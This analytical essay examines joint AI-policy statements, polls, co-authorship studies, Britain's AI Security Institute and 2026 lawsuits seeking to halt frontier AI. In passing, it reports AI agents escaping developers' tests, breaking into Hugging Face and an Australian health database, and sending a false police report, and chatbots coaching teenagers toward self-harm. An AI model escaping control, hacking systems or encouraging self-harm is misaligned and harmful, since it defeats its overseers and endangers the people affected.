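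The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark claimed from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not show this, because some of the 95% must have had no opinion or wanted milder rules. The 64% figure, already a majority, is the one that bears on the statement.

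### The long list of March 2026

By contrast, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists dozens of principles on human control, the concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. They include a version of the superintelligence prohibition and rules for chatbots that befriend children.

It comes much closer than the other four to logrolling, since unions, parents, churches and safety organisations can each find a demand of their own in it. The endorsers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the Congress of Christian Leaders; the conservative Institute for Family Studies; and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on the risk of human extinction, also endorsed it, as did Bannon,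 Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

People who sign a long text accept some passages they would have written differently. Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people control of their data, endorsed the declaration but noted that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter despite his disagreements with it, also signed the declaration.

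Some endorsers have direct experience of AI's present harms. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, signed on behalf of the foundation she set up. The Human Line Project, a support group for people whom chatbots have drawn into delusions, signed as an organisation. Critics of joint statements had complained that executives and professors speak over the people AI harms. That complaint applies less to this text than to the extinction statement, although a signature doesn't show how much say anyone had in the drafting.

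The length of the list doesn't indicate how much weight it carries, because anyone could add a name online and several people and organisations appear more than once. The endorsers include a school bus driver, a twelve-year-old boy and many one-person businesses.

### What the pollsters asked

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters about the declaration's principles on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The poll offers a rare chance to compare support for the two agendas among the same respondents.

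| Principle | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can understand, limit and override AI systems | 85% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | 83% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% |
| Companies must label AI content that looks human | 77% |
| No system may replicate itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% |
| Companies must test chatbots for risks such as suicidal thoughts before release | 74% |
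| Developers and deployers are liable for defects | 73% |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 69% |

Support for rules about shutdown and self-replication is about as high as support for rules about children and chatbots. The superintelligence prohibition had the least support of the eight, but only 9% disagreed with it and 22% took no side. These figures suggest that campaigners need not avoid the topic of loss of control for fear that voters will find it outlandish.

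The poll's weaknesses all tend to inflate support for the principles. An organisation that had helped to promote the principles paid for the poll. Few people will disagree with the statement that companies must not exploit children, and respondents who agree with one such statement tend to agree with the next. The headline result, that 80% prefer a "pro-human" future, comes from a choice between two packages. One promised human control, privacy, protected children, accountable companies and no concentration of power, and the other promised fast progress without heavy rules. A voter who cared only about children would have chosen the first package and counted as a supporter of everything in it.

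The party breakdown is more informative, because any bias in the wording affected both sides. Among Kamala Harris voters, 89% chose the first package, compared with 73% of Trump voters. That gap is small for American politics.

The institute's summary of the results covers children, family relationships, privacy, monopolies and liability, but not bias or discrimination. Philip Trippenbach, who endorsed the declaration, had found in a study of campaign messages that jobs and children moved people most. The declaration's promoters also emphasise children, but their summary reports no question about jobs.

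### A letter from inside the companies

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 five days later.

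They are concerned that AI systems may soon do most of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that each company and each country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

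The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", but they do want one to be possible. Checking that every laboratory had slowed down would require a monitoring system, just as arms-control treaties require inspectors, and nobody has built one.

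The letter does not mention bias, jobs, children or misinformation, but its signatories work for rival companies. A copy of the list from the first evening, preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names. By a rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI division.

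Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman is not among the prominent signatories on the first evening's list, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one leading American laboratory conspicuously missing, though Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023.

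Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, explains how the drafters got so many people to sign. They distinguished preparing for a slowdown from ordering one. They used the word "pace", which lacks the history of "pause". They also left out the full extent of what many of them fear, so signers didn't have to endorse a particular view of the danger.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the letter clause by clause and considered the last of these a serious fault. The opening line describes a better future only as "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and begin their joint statement by praising the commute. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" was doing "double duty", because readers would take it to mean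 models that sometimes break out of tests, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get the signatures.

Safety researchers had made a similar complaint about the Bletchley Declaration's wording on control. But the staff letter doesn't mention present harms, so including them can't explain its vague language. The drafters made it vague to satisfy colleagues who agreed on the subject but disagreed about how bad things were.

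### A statement against one company

In July Amodei signed a warning that automated research might escape control. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, accuses his company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories say that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a reckless grab for power justified by appeals to the common good.

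The Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*. In its own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center wrote that it had "joined" the signatories. The statement had about 430 signatories by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market launch"), and the Center counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

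The signatories share a target but little else. They include Soares, who thinks companies should stop building towards superintelligence altogether, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who leads effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Other early signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted predictions of AI doom; the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face; Max Tegmark; and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl.

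The phrase "self-serving regulation" shows how people who disagree can sign the same statement. An accelerationist will object to the regulation, a safety researcher may object that Anthropic wanted rules too weak to bind it, and someone from the ethics community will recognise regulatory capture. The text contains no policy, so they could sign without agreeing on measures, trading demands or giving up a position. It would be of little use to a legislator, but it was never meant for one. Investors could see from it that people with little else in common distrusted the company.

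The statement covered only power and control, and also left out the ethics community's complaint against Anthropic. When Anthropic amended its safety policy, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about ordinary harm, such as chatbot errors. The institute reproduced her remarks in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Both sides thought Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved, so the drafters would have given up little by adding a sentence about present harms.

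The quarrel has done more to divide the safety community than to unite the two communities. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that grew out of fear for humanity's survival and is now losing the allies who helped create it.

### Where the ethics researchers were

Some well-known people from the ethics community signed, but usually only one or two per text. The table gives examples from the names that the organisers of each text published.

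| Text | AI safety | AI ethics | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks | Kate Crawford; the group Connected by Data | Mary Robinson, Joseph Stiglitz, the head of Reporters Without Borders |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | No prominent name | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders |
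| Pro-human principles, March 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Malo Bourgon | Meredith Whittaker | Three union bodies, Christian groups, bereaved parents |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Jan Leike, Anca Dragan, Neel Nanda | Laura Weidinger | AI company staff in general |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark | Rumman Chowdhury | Guillaume Verdon, Steven Pinker, Bill McKibben |

Kate Crawford's signature is the most striking, because she wrote in 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted people from discrimination by existing systems. The red lines call says that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. Crawford may not believe this, and the organisers warn that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views, but she evidently no longer thought such a claim was a reason not to sign. Connected by Data, which coordinated the October 2023 letter calling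 the Bletchley summit "overly focused on speculation", also signed the call.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute with Crawford. Laura Weidinger led one of the first broad surveys of the ethical and social risks of language models, and now works at Google. Rumman Chowdhury ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. The three signed very different texts, two of which do not mention present harms.

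As of April 2026, the Pro-Human declaration's signatories did not include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell or Joy Buolamwini, the ethics researchers best known for the distraction argument. Deborah Raji, who worked with Buolamwini on later audits, had not signed either. The AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among its organisations. Gebru calls claims of existential risk overblown, and for her, endorsing a ban on superintelligence would concede that somebody might build it. These absences don't show that anyone refused, since the organisers may never have asked and people who turn down a petition seldom announce it.

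One person, the policy writer Dean Ball, publicly argued against one statement and later signed another. He had said that any workable version of the superintelligence prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", but by July 2026 he had joined OpenAI and signed the staff letter, which asked for preparation rather than prohibition. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent".

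Most of the breadth came from people who belonged to neither community in 2023. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) presents this as the campaign's achievement, since its signatories come from economics, human rights and diplomacy as well as AI science. Unions and churches bring members, money and votes, which machine learning professors mostly cannot. The AFL-CIO, which signed the October 2023 letter, is something of a convert, as its technology institute now supports principles that include shutdown mechanisms and a superintelligence ban.

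The newcomers have changed what "present harms" means in these texts. Teachers and parents worry about children, actors about digital copies of themselves, and evangelicals about machines replacing family and faith. No comparable organisation on the lists represents people whom a biased program turns down for a loan or flags for a fraud investigation, and their problem has largely disappeared from the wording.

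### The UN panel

Scientists can also write about both agendas without asking for signatures. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of independent experts from all five UN regions, assesses evidence. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas: human rights, information and democracy; cultural life, personal autonomy and child safety; the science of AI and where it is heading; the economy; security and the environment; uses in fields such as health; and the management and reliability of AI systems.

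The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This applies both to a chatbot that a lonely teenager uses and to an agent that can break into a company. The panel also says that policymakers need evidence to govern well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it "may be too late to ...". Safety researchers have made the same argument for years about irreversible harm. An ethics researcher could answer that the evidence on biased software was clear by 2018, so a lack of evidence no longer excuses inaction.

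Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, released a joint message alongside the report. Both had signed the red lines call, whose organisers hoped the panel would write a short brief on which limits are clear enough to verify. The panel had promised briefs on fast-moving issues, and in September it published one on loss of control. That summer, AI agents had broken out of their developers' tests and into other companies' systems.

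A separate brief avoids the problem Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw in the Paris summit, where every subject competed for the same two days. The panel could cover loss of control at length without cutting material on child safety, and do so when governments were paying attention.

*Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP report of 22 September in Deccan Chronicle, says that panel members warned that week against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. It also cites a former Google DeepMind research engineer who thought it might already be "too late to avoid" AI wiping out humanity. Scientists may take loss of control seriously, and expect agents to keep escaping from tests, without thinking extinction is unavoidable. The panel also reports to every government, so it has to keep the trust of those that doubt extinction is possible at all.

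## Whether shared statements led to shared work

If signing joint statements led people to work together, the effect should show up in what researchers publish, how public bodies use their staff, and what campaigners ask of legislators and judges. Two studies have measured the research side, though neither was designed to test the effect of any statement.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They labeled papers with only safety keywords as safety, papers with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 papers with both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

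In the study, 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people with the same label, a measure called homophily. The share of links that stay within the field is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These figures are consistent with the overall share, because for every 100 links across the divide they imply about 277 links among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. If people in a network with those proportions chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would stay within one field, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

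The arithmetic also allows no third category, yet about half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each one to a single field. Either way, the headline figure does not show the people most likely to be doing shared work.

They also asked how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety authors to ethics authors. (In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute the figure to 5% of papers, but their results rank authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% still appeared in 86.4% of the chains. Prolific authors connect almost everybody in any co-authorship network, and the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage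 points.

The distance between the fields is also modest. In the data, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could be labeled as safety. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They removed many of the irrelevant papers with the language model, but still used the keywords to assign each remaining paper to a field.

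### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field, which co-authorship can't show. Their 3,555 papers run up to July 2025 and come half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety publications, including preprints from 35 laboratories and research groups. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which produces four modes:

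| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The total is 3,536 papers, which excludes 19 whose full text was not available online. In critical bridging, researchers state where the fields disagree but still look for problems to solve together. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%) and less likely to bridge (1.19% against 2.14%).

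Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement, the mode of 95.4% of the papers, as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on noisy training data has no particular reason to mention fairness, yet it is grouped with papers that omit the subject on purpose. Coexistence, the second row of the table, has a similar problem. It is defined as acknowledging the other side only rhetorically, but it requires a high integration score, which the scoring guide reserves for papers that explicitly connect the two fields' concerns. Some of the 72 papers in this group may well be shared work. Counting all of them would raise the total to 131, still under 4%.

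Using an AI model as judge adds further doubt. The two researchers scored 272 papers and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, the researchers then read its explanations and changed their own scores if they were convinced. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but part of that increase comes from the researchers adopting the model's scores. They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model had first called disengaged. If one in a hundred of the rest belonged in critical bridging, the number of papers in that category would rise from 59 to more than 90.

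The bridging papers cover a narrow range of subjects. Almost a third deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. None deals with making models resist attack, the subject of a fifth of disengaged papers. Supporters of agreement without shared reasons regard auditing and incident reporting as natural common ground. The theme that includes these topics appears in 13 of the 38 bridging safety papers but only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. Ethics researchers write a great deal about audits, but seldom in papers that also take up the safety community's arguments.

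There is weak evidence of change over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers using a program that turns text into numbers, and found that safety papers have grown more similar to ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike, could explain some of the increase. Roytburg and Miller chart how many papers each field published per year but give no yearly figure for homophily.

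So neither study can show whether a joint statement changed anything. A proper test would compare signatories with similar researchers who did not sign, before and after the signing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their data, so anyone could sort the 59 papers by date, but there are only a handful per year, too few to detect the effect of a summit. Their collection also ends two months before the red lines call of September 2025, so it doesn't cover the broader coalitions that came later.

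Researchers have at least built one shared venue, a professional body called the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller presented their study to the association and praised it for bringing the fields together, but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### The British institute that dropped bias

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit with a remit that covered both present harms and catastrophic risk. A week later, ministers told Parliament that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This stated remit was broader than the Bletchley Declaration's programme of work, which covered only frontier risk.

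The remit lasted 15 months. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

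Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with what his predecessors had told Parliament in 2023. Either the institute had never done much about bias, and the mention of bias in its remit had meant little, or it had, and Kyle was ending that work while denying any change. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, supported the first explanation, saying that its focus had been on security "from the start".

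The institute dropped only some present harms. It kept those that the police would recognise as crimes, and gained a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. It dropped bias, the ethics community's central concern, which companies and public offices can cause without breaking any criminal law. It also dropped misinformation, which was in the 2023 remit but not in the new lists.

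The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle (2025) still raised it near the end of a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. The letter cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

In the letter, Kyle gave several reasons for the change. AI systems had become steadily better at tasks that matter to national security, and the public would expect the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks. The government also hoped that stronger protection would make people more confident about using AI, which would help the economy. He did not mention the United States, but the timing suggests that American politics may have played a part. In Paris, JD Vance had just attacked European rules on misinformation, and the phrase "bias or freedom of speech" pairs the ethics community's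 main concern with the Trump administration's main complaint. The institute also depended on American companies for early access to their models, and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Dropping bias would have been an easy way to keep the institute out of the dispute over speech. This is an inference, since no public document shows that Washington asked for it.

Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination. Before Bletchley, the British government had similarly left bias to other bodies. Kyle gave no budget for his department's work on bias in either the letter or the statement.

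Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had once promised to tackle through the institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected instead to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier models are themselves insecure.

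The British case fits the ethics critics' fears better than the safety researchers'. One institute covered both agendas, and the minister kept catastrophic risk and removed bias. A safety researcher could reply that the institute was vulnerable in February 2025 because people associated "safety" with bias, and that it kept its testing work by dropping that association. Both accounts may be right.

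### One coalition, two bills

In 2024 Encode Justice, the youth group behind the joint platform of October 2023, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and let the state sue them if they did not. The other sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill.

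California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used for high-risk decisions, as an ethics researcher might have. A year later he signed SB 53, which Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

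The alliance therefore got a law on its second attempt, with lighter duties than in the first bill. Its supporters were a broad group, but both bills dealt with catastrophic risk and would not have helped someone whom a biased program had turned down for a flat. It is also unclear whether the 2023 platform made the alliance possible, since these groups might have worked together anyway.

### Asking a judge to stop the frontier

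Other campaigners have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's (2026) Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, described the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, formerly New Jersey's attorney general, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

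The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which campaigners more often use against misleading advertising and similar practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
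- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

A private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies' models could cause.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI's escaped agents, then describes agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

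That sentence separates them from Timnit Gebru and others who regard such warnings as marketing. The two positions are hard to combine in court. If the warnings are hype, they are poor evidence that the technology is dangerous, though they might support a claim that the companies misled customers. If they are sincere, they come close to an admission, and the companies will have to explain why they kept building. The break-ins matter because they give the plaintiffs evidence that doesn't depend on what an executive believed.

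The plaintiffs seek a remedy that comes almost entirely from the safety agenda. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best at the time of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into stronger ones. Chatbots already on sale could remain on sale, including those that parents blame for harming their children. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

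State governments have gone further in joining the two agendas. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, after that filing, that the company had paused training its most capable models. The timing does not show that the suit caused the pause, which ended on 1 October. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

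Those eight suits rely on evidence of present harms, but part of the requested remedy concerns misalignment. That may be difficult to defend, because judges usually expect an order to address the wrong the plaintiff has proved, and a chatbot's advice to a teenager is weak evidence of the dangers of automated research. A judge could award the penalties and refuse the limits on self-improving AI.
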